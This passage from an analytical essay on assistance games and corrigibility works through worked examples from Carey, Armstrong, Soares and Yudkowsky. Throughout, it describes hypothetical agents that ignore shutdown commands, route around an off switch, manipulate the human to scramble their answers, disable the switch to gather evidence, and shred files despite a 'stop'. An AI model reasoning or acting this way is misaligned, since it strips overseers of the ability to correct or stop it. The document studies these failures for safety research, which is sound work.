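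The faulty agent can't learn this. Its reward function ranks the risky action higher for both values of $\theta$, so it expects a competent human to recommend that action every time. It treats a recommendation of the safe action as a slip that is equally likely under either value, so its belief stays at one half. The sign error makes both the agent's objective and its interpretation of the evidence wrong, because the agent uses the reward function for both.

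Better evidence wouldn't help either. If the faulty agent became certain that $\theta$ was 1, it would value the risky action at 54 and prefer it even more strongly. Knowing $\theta$ raises the best expected payoff from 1 to 1.5 in the true model, but doesn't raise it at all in the faulty agent's model. The graph admits value of information for the preference node and a response incentive on the human's recommendation, but the faulty agent's model has neither.

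Whatever the human recommends, the faulty agent takes the risky action. If the human always recommends the right one, the game is worth:

| Case | Probability | True reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta = 0$, either agent | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| $\theta = 1$, correct agent | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| $\theta = 1$, faulty agent | 0.05 | −50 | −2.5 |
| Total | | | −1.05 |

Without the possibility of a sign error, the total would be 1.5. Carey's shorter argument is that no outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95 percent of cases cannot make up for a contribution of −2.5. The human would do better not to use the agent.

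Whether the total is negative depends on the numbers. If the probability of a sign error is $q$ and everything else stays the same, the game is worth $1.5 - 25.5q$, which is positive when $q$ is below about 5.9 percent. The threshold falls as the possible loss grows. If the risky action could lose 5,000 instead of 50, an error rate of 0.06 percent would make the game's value negative.

Carey notes that a wrong prior would produce the same behaviour as a sign error. If an agent has the correct reward function but assigns zero probability to $\theta = 1$, it values the risky action at 2 and the safe one at 1, so it also ignores every recommendation.

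### Adding a button

Now suppose the human can recommend shutting down, which is worth 0, after the agent has chosen the risky action but before the action has any effect. Off switches are meant for this situation. When $\theta$ is 1, the human can still prevent the loss of 50 if the faulty agent listens.

The faulty agent does not shut down when instructed to. In its model, continuing is worth 2 or 54 and shutting down is worth 0, so it treats the instruction as another mistake. The 5 percent case therefore still contributes −2.5, and the game's expected value is still negative. This is consistent with the off-switch theorem, under which the agent is guaranteed a positive incentive to wait only if it thinks its action might do harm. The faulty agent is uncertain whether the action is worth 2 or 54, but it considers neither possibility harmful.

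In the next version, programmers hard-code the agent to shut down whenever the human tells it to. It makes all its other decisions as before. The human can now recommend the safe action and, if the agent takes the risky one anyway, order it to shut down. They don't have to know in advance whether the agent is faulty, because its disobedience reveals it. A correct agent earns 1 and a faulty one 0, so the game is worth

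$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9.$$

Carey needs only one strategy with a positive value, and this one doesn't use what the human knows about $\theta$. A human who recommended the risky action when $\theta$ was 0, and let it go ahead, would average 1.45, only 0.05 less than with an agent that could never be faulty.

The gain disappears if the agent can bypass the shutdown button. Carey adds a third action that leads to the same risky outcome without passing through the state in which the human can order a shutdown. The faulty agent takes this route, and the 5 percent case again results in a loss of 2.5. The agent doesn't expect the human to disagree with it, because its model assumes they have the same goal. But the model also includes a small chance that the human says "shut down" at random, and the agent is hard-coded to obey, so it avoids the button to prevent a mistaken shutdown.

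| Version of the game | What the faulty agent does when $\theta = 1$ | Can the human expect to gain? |
|---|---|---|
| No button | Takes the risky action | No |
| Button, agent decides whether to obey | Ignores the instruction | No |
| Button, obedience hard-coded | Shuts down | Yes, at least 0.9 |
| Same, with a way around the button | Avoids the button | No |

### The requirements for corrigibility

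Carey compares these results with the requirements that Soares and colleagues set out for an agent with a shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have also written a utility function as a first attempt at stating their goals, and they don't trust it. Soares and colleagues look for a way to combine this function with an incentive to shut down, so that the agent meets five conditions:

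1. It has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises the programmers' utility function.

They also describe corrigibility more broadly. A corrigible agent should at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It shouldn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as the button breaks, the agent should repair it or at least tell them. It should also preserve their ability to correct it as it changes itself or creates new systems.

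The second and third conditions prevent opposite errors. An agent that places too little value on being shut down will try to stop people from pressing the button, while one that places too much value on it may misbehave on purpose so that someone presses it. The fourth and fifth conditions are in tension, because keeping every new subsystem obedient takes time and effort that the agent could have spent on its task. Soares and colleagues don't know how much time and effort an agent should be willing to spend on this.

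Carey uses the first four conditions and finds a game that violates each:

| Condition | How the agent violates it |
|---|---|
| Shut down when told | With an ordinary button, the faulty agent ignores the instruction |
| Don't prevent the button from being used | With hard-coded obedience, it goes around the button |
| Don't press your own button | It shuts itself down if designers have tried to fix the problem by paying it a large reward for shutdown |
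| Build only agents that obey shutdown commands | It goes around the button, if this stands for turning itself into an agent without one |

The first two violations result directly from the sign error. The third requires a badly chosen repair. The fourth comes from interpreting the detour a second way, since no agent in these games literally builds another agent. The games show that a value-learning agent can fail each condition, but not how often one would.

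Nayebi proves more generally that no single reward function can meet all five conditions in every problem of a certain class. These problems contain a shutdown action, an action that replaces the agent's future rewards with a large constant, and catastrophic states that people consider bad but the reward function scores as positive. Because the theorem assumes the reward function is wrong about these states, it doesn't cover an agent whose reward function is right everywhere.

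### Doesn't every design fail if someone builds it wrongly?

A defender of assistance games can accept all of Carey's results and answer that they prove very little. The theorems about deference state their assumptions, and Carey's agents violate them, so the agents' failures don't show that the theorems are wrong. Milli and colleagues, for instance, proved that an agent with correct beliefs does no harm on average by departing from the human's orders. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues never said that their result would hold if the model were wrong, and they named misspecification as a subject for future work.

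Carey agrees that the theorems hold when their assumptions do, but disagrees about what an off switch is for. People install one for the case in which every other safeguard has failed, including the care they took over the prior and the reward function. A switch that works only if these are free of critical errors will fail in that case. Carey seems right on this point, and the comparison with bridges supports Carey's view, because engineers don't make a bridge's emergency barriers depend on the calculation used to show that the bridge will stand.

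Carey considers it unrealistic to hope, as the defender might, that careful designers will make the agent uncertain about everything that matters. Exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and preferences is intractable, so designers will have to use many approximations. Each one would have to be free of bugs and leave the agent able to learn whatever turns out to matter in any future situation. Checking for particular errors doesn't solve this problem, because an agent can pass a check on its model of the human and still be wrong about its own actions.

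Neth describes this as a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that AI agents will defer. Real agents may not satisfy the strong assumptions that lead to interesting guarantees, and weaker assumptions apply to more agents but prove little. Neth allows that some set of assumptions might be both realistic and useful, but doubts that anyone knows enough about future AI agents to identify it.

Carey's proposal is to make deference depend on less. Some part of the system must work for the button to work, but it could be one small module, simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously. The value-learning system around it would have to meet three conditions, even if its prior, its reward function or its list of available actions were wrong:

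1. The module watches for shutdown commands and can override the system's actions.
2. The system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The system has some small incentive to keep the module.

Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe such systems within CIRL, but doesn't construct one. The game with hard-coded obedience meets the first condition, and the detour shows why the second is harder. Programmers can verify that the module will obey an order that reaches it. But whether the agent lets the order reach the module depends on what the agent expects to gain by avoiding the order, which it calculates from the same prior and reward function that may be wrong.

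If the second condition fails, the module only restrains an agent that already has a reason to escape it. Soares and colleagues advise against building such an agent, even if its designers are confident that it will fail to escape. They compare restraining one to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling unit to counteract the heater.

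## What happens when the agent misreads human behaviour?

In Carey's game, the faulty agent dismissed a correct recommendation as a slip because its reward function was wrong. An agent with a correct prior and reward function can make the same kind of mistake if it is wrong about how preferences lead to actions. The influence diagram represents the agent's assumption about this as the rule attached to the arrow from $\Theta^H$ to $A^H$, and an error in that rule can distort everything the agent learns about the preferences.

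### Why the agent can't learn the rule from data

An agent can usually improve its predictions by comparing them with what happens. To learn how the human's preferences lead to actions, it would need examples of both, but it sees only the actions. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a direct-learning agent can't learn this relationship, called the likelihood, from data within the model, so the designer has to specify it.

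Suppose the human says "paperclips" in 80 percent of rounds. This fits someone who wants paperclips and says the wrong word 20 percent of the time just as well as someone who wants staples and says the wrong word 80 percent of the time. A million more rounds would make the 80 percent estimate more precise but wouldn't show which person the agent is dealing with.

### Getting the human's reliability wrong

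Designers usually assume that people do roughly what is best for them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list the three most common versions of this assumption: the human acts optimally, follows the Boltzmann model, or balances reward against randomness in a way called causal entropy maximisation. Written out in full, the Boltzmann model is

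$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^H(s,\theta,a^H)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^H(s,\theta,a')}},$$

where $Q^H$ is what an action is worth to the human and the sum runs over all the actions they could have chosen. The designer has to choose $\beta$, the human's reliability.

A wrong choice can reverse what the agent infers. Suppose the agent considers two possibilities equally likely: either staples are worth 10 more to the human than paperclips, or paperclips are worth 1 more than staples. The chance that the human picks staples is then:

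| | If $\beta = 0.1$ | If $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Staples are worth 10 more | 73% | 99.995% |
| Paperclips are worth 1 more | 48% | 27% |

The human strongly prefers staples and has a $\beta$ of 0.1. Out of ten choices, they pick staples seven times and paperclips three, which is typical for such a person. An agent that knows $\beta$ puts the probability that they prefer staples at 73 percent, but an agent that assumes a $\beta$ of 1 concludes that they prefer paperclips, at odds of more than 400 million to one.

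The second agent expects someone with so much at stake to pick paperclips about once in 22,000 choices, but it has seen this three times in ten. Seven choices of staples from someone who slightly prefers paperclips would be much less surprising. Further choices in the same proportion make the agent more certain of the wrong answer. Underestimating $\beta$ is safer in this example, because an agent that assumes a value of 0.1 when the true value is 1 still tends towards the right answer, but more slowly.

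No value of $\beta$ makes the Boltzmann model fit a person whose errors follow a pattern, because the model treats mistakes as random slips that should average out. If someone always takes the nearest box, they make the same mistake every time, and the agent concludes that the person strongly prefers whatever is in it.

### Any preference can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why the agent can't learn the human's biases and preferences together without further assumptions. They describe a human by a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all of the human's rationality and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the human's actual policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. To make the agent's task easier, they assume that it already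 knows $\pi$ perfectly.

For every reward function, there is a planner that makes the pair compatible. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$. A human who makes staples all day might therefore be any of these people:

| What the human wants | How the human decides |
|---|---|
| Staples | Does what is best for getting them |
| Nothing (every outcome has reward 0) | Makes staples regardless of what they want |
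| To take exactly the actions they do take | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly those actions | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Only the first row is a sensible description, but a preference for simple explanations doesn't favour it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, the three odd explanations are among the simplest. Any compatible pair contains enough information to reproduce the policy, and each odd pair contains little more than that. A realistic account of someone's values and biases takes a longer program.

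Simplicity also can't rule out the exact opposite of the right answer. If $-p$ is the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative, then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Someone who competently pursues $R$ behaves just like someone who wants the opposite and systematically fails to get it. The second description is only a few symbols longer. These simplicity results are partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann can only argue that the results hold for any reasonable language.

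For an assistance-game agent, the difficulty appears in the likelihood:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p).$$

The agent can't compute the left side without $P(p)$, its prior over the ways people might decide, and it can't get that prior from behaviour alone. Watching the human in more situations resolves some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but not necessarily this one. Asking the human doesn't solve the problem either, because their answers are also behaviour. Without any assumption about the planner, every policy the agent might follow risks at least half of the worst possible loss.

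Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must add "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable interpretation of a person's behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be. There is still hope for preference learning, because people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree, which suggests that they share such assumptions. A designer could try to build these in, but couldn't tell from the human's behaviour alone whether they were the right ones.

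### Is a nearly correct model good enough?

According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), psychology can make models of human behaviour more accurate, but no realistic model will be completely free of error. It therefore matters in practice whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred preferences.

Skalse and Abate make this question precise. The human turns their true reward function $R^*$ into behaviour by some rule $g$, while the learner assumes a rule $f$. With enough data, the learner arrives at a reward function $\hat R$ that would produce the observed behaviour under its own rule:

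$$f(\hat R) = g(R^*).$$

They call $f$ robust to $g$, up to a tolerance $\epsilon$, if $\hat R$ is guaranteed to be within $\epsilon$ of $R^*$. (They add some technical conditions, for example that the human never behaves in a way the learner considers impossible.)

This definition requires a sensible measure of distance between reward functions. Comparing the numbers directly can be misleading. A reward of 0.01 per box of staples is numerically close to −0.01, but the first encourages the agent to make staples and the second discourages it. Rewards of 1 and 100 per box are far apart but lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

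If the human follows the Boltzmann model and the learner knows its parameters, the learner recovers the right ranking. But the analysis suggests that a very mild error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. This is a worst-case result about what a designer can guarantee, and it doesn't show that large errors are typical. The definition also lets the designer exclude some reward functions in advance, which can make a guarantee easier to obtain. The guarantee then depends somewhat less on the human model and more on the prior, and wrongly excluding a preference causes the problem described in the previous section.

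### Options the human never considered

The sum in the Boltzmann formula runs over the human's options, so the agent also has to know what the options were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but its packaging is dull and the shopper never notices it. If the flashy packet was the only option they saw, they would have bought it whatever their tastes, so the purchase doesn't show what they like. An agent that thinks they compared both packets concludes that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

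Freedman and colleagues tested such errors on four small simulated grids containing lava. A simulated human demonstrated the best route it had considered, and the agent inferred the human's preferences about lava and route length. The researchers then compared the agent's performance with how it would have performed if it had known which routes the human had really considered. Regret is the reward lost through the error, so negative regret means the error helped.

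| Did the human consider the best route? | The agent's list of the human's options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly different | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Partly different | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't make the agent's behaviour worse. Freedman and colleagues prove that the first two rows must cancel out exactly. If the human would make the same choice from either list, swapping the real list with the assumed one turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one.

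The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst of which reached 24.7. In one example, the human knew only two bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The agent's list contained that route, but every other route on it was shorter and had less lava. To the agent, the human seemed to have picked the worst route available, so it inferred that they liked lava and long routes, when in fact they disliked both.

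Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the agent a list that is too long, since a longer list is more likely to contain something worse than what the human chose. But in another of their tests, one extra option led to a regret of 0.67. The human considered only routes that ended at the goal, as a person might on hearing the word "goal", and had to cross lava to get there. The agent's list also included a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Most of the other lists were random, so the averages don't show how often people's actual blind spots would cause harm.

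This kind of error is easy to detect if the human does something the agent had thought impossible. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the agent then fall back on a safe default.

### Reading a human it has manipulated

Human behaviour can be difficult to interpret even when the agent doesn't interfere with it. An agent that can influence the human's behaviour has a further problem, which Armstrong describes in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*. Suppose the agent has one manipulative action, such as trickery, drugs or effective propaganda. If the agent uses it, the human pursues one goal from then on. Otherwise, they pursue another. The agent can predict this but doesn't know which goal is really the human's.

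In the office, the human might ask for staples if left alone and for paperclips after some propaganda. No ordinary reward function fits this pattern, because the request depends on what happened at the start. If the designer allows rewards that depend on the whole history, then a reward function that favours paperclips when someone has persuaded the human to want them, and staples otherwise, does fit. The agent can then regard the human as rationally reporting a fixed preference. Nothing the agent does changes $\Theta^H$, so the diagram still rules out an instrumental control incentive on the preferences.

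But if the agent can provide paperclips worth 90 or staples worth only 50, it will start with the propaganda. In Armstrong's view, the agent is in practice choosing the human's reward, even though in theory it isn't. Its decision also depends on an arbitrary scale. Halving the value of everything that happens after the propaganda makes the paperclips worth 45, and the agent leaves the human alone. Both versions of the reward predict the same human behaviour, because rescaling a reward doesn't change which actions are best, so the agent can only use the prior to choose between them.

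Armstrong argues that having the agent recognise propaganda as manipulation doesn't solve the problem, because an agent able to classify all its manipulative actions wouldn't have had the problem in the first place. One commenter suggested that CIRL may be unable to represent manipulation, because both players see the whole state and the model can't include a change inside the human's head. Another thought the failing was minor, since an AI system can hardly be expected to work out what people want when they can't do so themselves. That defence is fair when the human was already confused, but weaker when the human knew what they wanted until the agent interfered.

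Carey and Everitt give an example in which only the effect of manipulation is in doubt. The agent can shut down or carry out one of two tasks, and the human is equally likely to want each of these three options. A task they want is worth 1, a task they don't want −1, and shutting down 0. The human tells the agent which option they want. Before that, the agent can manipulate them, which adds, say, 0.5 if it then carries out a task.

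Manipulation also scrambles the human's answer. If the three options are arranged in a circle, a manipulated human in one possible world names the option after the one they want. In another possible world, they name the option before it. The two worlds are otherwise identical. The expected payoffs are:

| The agent's policy | World where the human names the next option | World where the human names the previous option |
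|---|---|---|
| Leave the human alone and do as they say | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Manipulate, and decode for "next" | 1 | −0.33 |
| Manipulate, and decode for "previous" | −0.33 | 1 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 |

A scrambled answer is as informative as an honest one to anyone who knows the code, so the agent loses no information by manipulating the human. If it gives the "next" world a probability of 0.9, it expects 0.87 from manipulating and 0.67 from leaving the human alone, so it manipulates. If it is wrong about which world it is in, the human would have been better off if it had shut down. An agent that leaves the human alone and does as they say gets 0.67 in both worlds, without having to know what manipulation would have done.

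The payoffs printed in the paper don't quite produce this result. The printed bonus is 1, which cancels the loss from an unwanted task, so an agent that misreads the answer gets 0, no worse than if it had shut down, whereas the text gives −2/3. Any bonus below 1 produces the intended loss, provided the agent is confident enough in the wrong world to manipulate.

Carey and Everitt also prove that a CIRL agent shuts down whenever it should if four conditions hold. Its observations must reveal the human's preferences with certainty, and it must be able to carry out the shutdown. The human must never ask for shutdown when continuing would be better. The agent must know everything the human has seen. An agent that was certain of the wrong code would believe it met the first condition.

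### Can the agent notice that its model is wrong?

Milli and colleagues tested several kinds of wrong model in simulations of their game of repeated orders. In their standard setting, the agent has ten possible actions in each round. Each action is described by ten features, and the human's preferences are weights on those features. The agent could be missing some features the human cares about, have extra ones that don't matter, or misjudge how rational the human is.

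Assuming the wrong rationality level made no difference to an agent that used the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the human's orders most probable regardless of the prior. In the Boltzmann model, the orders depend only on the weights multiplied by $\beta$. An agent that assumes half the true $\beta$ infers weights twice as large, which favour the same actions. The agent in the staples example couldn't compensate this way because it considered only two possible strengths of preference. An agent that follows the optimal Bayesian policy is also vulnerable, because its prior makes some strengths more probable than others. Milli and colleagues suggest that designers may therefore do better with a policy that tolerates errors in the model, even if it isn't optimal in theory.

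Missing features are more dangerous than extra ones. Suppose the agent describes three actions by two features, with scores of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the human orders the middle one. No weighting of the features makes the middle action better than both others, so the agent won't follow the order, even though the human may have a good reason involving a third feature the agent doesn't know about. Milli and colleagues found that an agent with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that followed every order. An agent with extra features was more obedient and still did better than one that obeyed blindly. They conclude that a designer who wants the agent to err on the side of obedience should give it the more complex model.

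"Should Robots Be Obedient?" reports that an agent using the maximum likelihood estimate should almost always follow the human's first order, because some set of weights will usually justify a single order. If the agent disobeys that order, its model is probably missing a feature.

In a policy-mixing proposal that Carey describes, the agent initially obeys the human and tests how accurately its model predicts the human's orders. If the predictions are good, the agent starts to act on its own estimate of the human's preferences; otherwise, it defers to the human from then on.

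This test would detect the agent that misjudged the human's reliability. That agent concludes that the human slightly prefers paperclips, so it expects them to choose staples 27 percent of the time, but they choose staples 70 percent of the time. However, the test measures only how well the agent predicts behaviour, and an agent can predict behaviour perfectly while being wrong about preferences. For example, an agent could believe that the human wants the opposite of what they pursue but is terrible at getting it, and still predict every order correctly. Carey and Everitt's agent with the wrong code also predicts correctly until it manipulates someone, because the two worlds differ only in what a manipulated human says.

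In Carey's own counterexample, the agent fails because of a programming error, not a mistake about the human. In each round, the human chooses between a better action $a^+$ and a worse action $a^-$. The error makes the agent treat the two as a single action $a$, and it performs $a^-$ whenever it decides to perform $a$. During the test period, the human keeps choosing $a^+$. The agent records this as $a$, as it predicted, and passes the test with perfect accuracy. It then performs $a^-$ in every round, and the losses can grow without limit. If $a^+$ is shutting down, an agent that has passed the test will ignore every later instruction to shut down.

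## Does an agent that has learned enough stop listening?

Carey's last agent ignores shutdown instructions because its test period failed to reveal a programming error. An agent without such an error can also stop following instructions because it has learned a lot. It consults the human because the answer is evidence about the human's preferences, and it loses this reason once the answer could no longer change its decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

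### One more piece of evidence

Suppose again that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise, and that the human gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. Waiting for the human has an expected value of 6 and acting has an expected value of 4, so the agent waits. If the human says "stop", the probability that the action is good drops to 21 percent, and the agent has no reason to object.

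Now suppose the agent first finds a record of what the human chose in a similar case. Such records are correct 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent of the human's errors today. This one favours the action, so the odds rise from 7:3 to 63:3, a probability of about 0.955.

| Favourable records | Probability that the action is good | Act | Wait | Probability after "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
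| None | 70% | 4 | 6 | 21% |
| One | 95.5% | 9.1 | 8.5 | 70% |
| Two | 99.5% | 9.9 | 8.9 | 95.5% |

With one favourable record, the agent has a 4.5 percent chance of being wrong if it acts. This is below the human's 10 percent, so it no longer waits. If the human says "stop" anyway, the command and the record cancel out because they are equally reliable. The chance that acting is right returns to 70 percent, where acting is worth 4, so the agent overrides the command. The command lowered the agent's confidence, but not enough to change its decision. If the record had been unfavourable, the agent would still have waited for the human.

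In the influence diagram, the extreme case is an agent that observes $\Theta^H$ itself, so the command has no value of information for it. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), a discussion among AI safety researchers, Soares gives the example of an agent that destroys someone's brain to scan it, despite their protests. The agent can then disregard what the person's coworkers say, because the scan already contains the information it wanted from them.

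### Disabling the switch first and learning later

An agent that expects to learn more may have a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an agent that considers three utility functions equally likely to be correct. No outcome is nearly the best for all three. The agent starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and infers that the correct one must be the second or the third.

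Suppose a compromise between these two would score 50 out of 100 under either, and humans working without the agent would score 60 under the right one. If the agent has to choose now, it prefers to shut down because the humans know what to aim for, even though the agent may be a much better planner.

Yudkowsky points out that the agent can instead prevent the shutdown, gather evidence until it knows which utility function is right, and then pursue that one. If this achieves close to 100, shutting down is no longer attractive.

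The off-switch example leads to the same result. Suppose the agent, still at 70 percent, can consult two records before it acts:

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 |
| Let the human decide | 6 |
| Leave the switch working, consult the records, and act if both the human and the evidence allow it | 6.18 |
| Disable the switch, then weigh the human's answer together with the records | 6.72 |

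A mistaken "stop" is final if the switch works, but if the agent has disabled the switch, two favourable records can outweigh the mistake. The agent therefore gains 0.54 by disabling the switch, even though it would obey a "stop" if it had to decide on its current evidence.

An agent that follows Bayes' rule can't predict which way the records will move its belief, but it can predict that it will be better informed. Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently advanced agent that foresees the result of its learning will behave as though it had already reached that result. He thinks human-level reasoning, or perhaps less, is enough for this.

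If the agent knows that losing the switch would bother the human by more than 0.54, it leaves the switch alone. But the gain from disabling the switch, like the gain from asking intrusive questions, grows with the stakes. It would be 54 if the action were worth 1,000 or −1,000.

### Could designers keep the agent uncertain?

Designing the agent so that it never finds out which preferences are right would conflict with its reason for deferring, as Arbital explains. The agent defers because it thinks that what humans do depends on the right preferences, and if so, it can learn those preferences by watching humans. If humans would do the same thing whichever preferences were right, and this worked well in every case, the agent could probably find something that worked even better and do that instead.

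If no observation can reduce an agent's uncertainty, the agent is no more cautious than one with a fixed goal. It weights each utility function by its probability and maximises the average. In the office-supplies game, such an agent would make its mixed batch and have no use for the human's opinion.

The post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* concludes that caution comes from the information an agent expects to gain, and that being uncertain isn't enough. It measures this information by how much the agent expects its belief to change over the next $m$ steps:

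$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{KL}(b_{t+m} \,\|\, b_t)\,\big].$$

Here $b_t$ is the belief at time $t$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The post cites a theorem implying that this quantity falls towards zero fairly quickly as the agent carries out its policy. By then the agent needs to understand the human's preferences well, because it will soon have little reason to ask about them.

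Alternatively, designers could try to make the agent doubt its own reasoning. Programmers shut an agent down when they think it will reach the wrong conclusion even after seeing all the evidence. Ideally, the agent would think so too. But if the agent sees the programmers try to shut it down, it can use the attempt as evidence, correct its conclusion, and trust the corrected version.

Yudkowsky compares the belief the agent would need to a puzzle called Death in Damascus. You must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people extremely well, has told you that whichever you choose will be wrong. The agent would have to believe something similar about every conclusion it might reach about its goal, except shutdown. Some non-standard decision theories can represent the puzzle, but Yudkowsky doesn't know whether any of them leads to reasoning that designers could use.

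### When the evidence is one mistake repeated

If the agent's model is right, disabling the switch benefits the human on average, because the agent overrules them mostly when they are mistaken. But an agent with a wrong model will make the same calculation with the same confidence.

Suppose the action is to shred a cabinet of old files. Three colleagues each tell the agent that the human wants the files gone, and then the human says "stop". The agent knows such reports are right 70 percent of the time and wrongly assumes the three are independent. All three colleagues are repeating what one of them thought they heard in a meeting, so their reports together provide only as much evidence as one.

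| | Three independent reports (what the agent believes) | One report, repeated (the truth) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that shredding is good, before "stop" | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| The same, after "stop" | 76.7% | 37.7% |
| Expected value of shredding the files anyway | 5.3 | −2.5 |

The agent shreds the files, although it should have obeyed. Repeating the story adds no information, but each repetition makes the agent harder to correct. If ten colleagues had repeated it, the agent would have been 99.9 percent sure even after hearing "stop", while the true probability would still have been 37.7 percent.

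Yudkowsky expects errors of this kind to be normal. He thinks that, for any prior people currently know how to write down, the agent's conclusions after seeing all the evidence will probably be far from what people want. The agent would then also resist attempts to replace its prior, for the same reason that an agent with a fixed goal resists attempts to change it. Carey's agent with the sign error was unable to learn from the human from the start, whereas this one can start out uncertain and lose that uncertainty as it learns.

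### Russell's replies

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the research centre CHAI. Russell objects that an agent could be certain of very bad preferences only if its designers had given all others a prior probability of zero, as in the story of the coloured paperclips. He says designers should instead start with a weak prior that allows many preferences. The agent's belief would then converge gradually, and meanwhile it would act cautiously, ask permission and observe more.

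Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops asking when it expects to gain less from further evidence than it would lose by gathering it, even if it is still uncertain. It then maximises the average of the remaining possibilities.

A wide prior solves the problem of the coloured paperclips, because the agent can then learn that people don't want paperclips at all, but it doesn't correct a wrong model of the human. The agent that overestimated the human's reliability had included the true preference among the possibilities and still became almost certain of the wrong one. A wider range of possible preferences also wouldn't have helped the shredding agent learn that its colleagues' reports had a common source.

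Russell also argues that a small error would be tolerable. Suppose the prior excludes the true preferences but includes others so similar that an agent maximising them would give people 99.9 percent of what they could have had. People would probably still be far better off than without the agent. A comment on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* makes a similar point about a household robot, which doesn't need to find the best cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

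Russell is right about errors that leave people only 0.1 percent worse off. But the designers would have to know that their error would do so little harm, and Skalse and Abate's analysis suggests that even a mild error in the human model may do more. Yudkowsky expects that maximising the agent's final average would destroy everything people value.

Russell's remaining reply applies the off-switch theorem to the agent's plan to resist shutdown and gather evidence. "Do nothing and keep observing" is an action too, and the human may object to it, for instance because the agent is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks. Unless the agent is sure that observing is harmless, it should let the human decide whether it continues.

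Russell's argument works if the human never errs, because waiting for such a human is as good as knowing the preferences exactly. But if the human errs 10 percent of the time, the agent gains 0.54 by disabling the switch and consulting the records. The argument therefore depends on the human's reliability, which is what the agent can most easily misjudge.

### Is this a separate problem at all?

Defenders of assistance games have also argued that fully updated deference isn't a problem in itself. If the agent's prior includes the true preferences and its human model is correct, it refuses to shut down only when it judges that shutdown would be bad for the human. Overruling the human helps them if that judgement is right, and a more capable agent should be wrong less often. The remaining problem is misspecification, which is a risk for every method of learning preferences, and on this view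 critics should object to it directly.

This diagnosis seems right. In each harmful case above, the agent had a wrong prior or a wrong view of the evidence. But greater capability corrects only errors that the agent can recognise. The agent's model of the human determines what it counts as evidence about preferences, so a more capable agent with a wrong model may reach the wrong answer sooner. Carey's point about off switches also still applies, since people install them in case the model is wrong.

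A human who keeps objecting can persuade the agent, provided it counts each "stop" as separate evidence. If shredding the files were good, a human who errs independently 10 percent of the time would say "stop" ten times in a row only once in ten billion cases. The agent with three reports would give in after the second "stop", when its probability that shredding is good falls to 27 percent. But if it thinks the human has a lasting and irrational fear of shredding, ten commands give it no more evidence than one. It would then be undercounting ten sincere objections after overcounting three reports of a single rumour.

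### Does accepting correction for a while count as corrigibility?

In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, Rohin Shah, who has written on assistance games, offers CIRL as a counterexample to Yudkowsky's view that corrigibility conflicts with the kind of reasoning that makes an agent effective. A CIRL agent is an ordinary maximiser of expected payoff, yet while it is learning it asks the most important questions, takes great care with irreversible actions, and does things that are good under every likely preference. Shah concedes that such an agent "would not let you shut it down", and says this should make designers much more careful about misspecification.

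Yudkowsky replies that he would do all these things himself if he woke up in an alien world, and that he isn't corrigible. In his view, the agent asks questions because human behaviour is evidence about its target, which may have little to do with helping anyone. A weak CIRL agent would grab the hand of a person about to fall off a cliff, since its target probably favours that over letting them fall. Similarly, people in ancestral environments ate healthily because ice cream wasn't available. An agent that can reflect on its own future could notice that its interests match those of humans now but will diverge later.

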